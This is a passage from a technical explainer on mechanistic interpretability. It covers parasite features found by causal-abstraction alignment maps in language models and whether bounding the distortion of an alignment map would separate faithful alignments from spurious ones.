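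Sutter, Yao and colleagues also found parasite features in real models. In Pythia-1B, an alignment map made the gender of the subject appear to control the number of the verb. Their second example is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. When adding 27 and 64, a model might compute a variable that records whether to carry a one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B with rotations. When they followed the rotation with a linear map on just two coordinates, the interventions worked.

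However, removing those two dimensions from the hidden state lowered the model's arithmetic accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the dimensions were unused, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers could also connect the same carry information to adding or subtracting numbers other than 10, though no sensible addition algorithm would make that connection.

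In an intervention plot, the direction that separated the inputs for each parasite feature was at right angles to the one that steered the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions could coincide. In an earlier critique, Makelov and colleagues described a special case in which the separating direction has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a direction isn't necessarily a mistake. Sutter, Yao and colleagues object instead that the two directions have no causal connection in the network's normal operation. They concede that this independence is hard to define precisely.

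The distinction between present and used information also matters for methods that describe hidden states in words, because an accurate description of a state can include information that does not affect the model's answer.

### Would a Lipschitz bound on the alignment map help?

The lookup table in the theorem's proof can send neighbouring hidden states to points that are far apart. An obvious remedy is to require the alignment map φ to be bi-Lipschitz, but the proof doesn't establish whether this would work, because it allows φ to be discontinuous.

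If there are finitely many inputs, the theorem's conclusion still holds when we require only that the constants be finite. The lookup table prescribes the values of φ at finitely many points. In two or more dimensions, we can move these points to their destinations one at a time, along paths that avoid all the others, by smoothly deforming the space inside a thin tube around each path. The combined deformation is a bijection with a positive μ and a finite ν, and it agrees with the table at every point, though its distortion may be enormous.

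Limiting the size of the distortion does exclude some alignments. Let D be the distortion of φ. Take two bases whose hidden states are δ apart, and copy the same values from the same source into both. Applying φ multiplies their distance by at most its ν, copying identical values can't increase it, and applying φ⁻¹ multiplies it by at most 1/μ. The new states are therefore at most Dδ apart. Suppose that the algorithm predicts different answers for them, and that the network should give each answer with a margin of at least M. If the rest of the network has upper Lipschitz constant ν, the new states must be at least √2·M/ν apart, by the same argument as for certified radii. So

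D ≥ √2·M/(νδ).

An alignment with a limited distortion can't rely on differences that the network has almost erased. Sutter, Minder and colleagues measured such differences in the networks for the equality task. These are the smallest distances they found among about 1.3 million samples:

| | Same values for both equalities | Different values |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.011 |
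| Layer 2 | 0.00045 | 0.012 |
| Layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.015 |

The networks never gave two samples the same state, but they moved inputs with the same equality values very close together. An algorithm that stores the entire first vector has to tell such inputs apart. With M = 1 and ν = 10, distinguishing states 0.00033 apart requires a distortion of at least about 430, while distinguishing states 0.015 apart, as in the last column, requires at least about 9. A distortion limit of 50 would therefore exclude alignments that depend on the finer differences, but these minimums would not exclude the algorithm that computes both equalities.

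This may also explain why intervention accuracy in the experiments stayed at only around 50% for the algorithm that stores the first vector, even with nonlinear maps. The RevNet could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suggest that it lacked the capacity to separate such similar states.

A small distortion still does not guarantee that an alignment is faithful. The rotation in the example with the inert neuron produced a parasite feature even though its distortion is exactly 1, the lowest possible value. Any limit on distortion that excluded this rotation would therefore exclude every alignment map. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes a bound of this kind in its definition of a representation, which uses linear maps that never increase distances. It also notes that the alignment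 between a network and a simpler causal model is generally not unique.

Invertibility alone doesn't establish where a variable is located either. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a causal abstraction carries over to any bijective change of coordinates. The network and the algorithm still agree under corresponding interventions after such a change, so their agreement doesn't determine which part of the network represents which variable.

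Some intermediate limit on the distortion might separate real alignments from false ones, but this is therefore a conjecture. Sutter, Minder and colleagues varied the depth and width of their alignment maps but not their Lipschitz constants, and additive coupling layers like those in RevNet can have any distortion. Replacing these layers with BiLipNet layers would allow a direct test on random models, trained models and the networks with a known algorithm. Geiger and colleagues argue that the best way to study which mappings to allow is through generalisation and prediction. By that standard, a limit would be useful if the alignments it permits also predicted the effects of interventions on new kinds of input.
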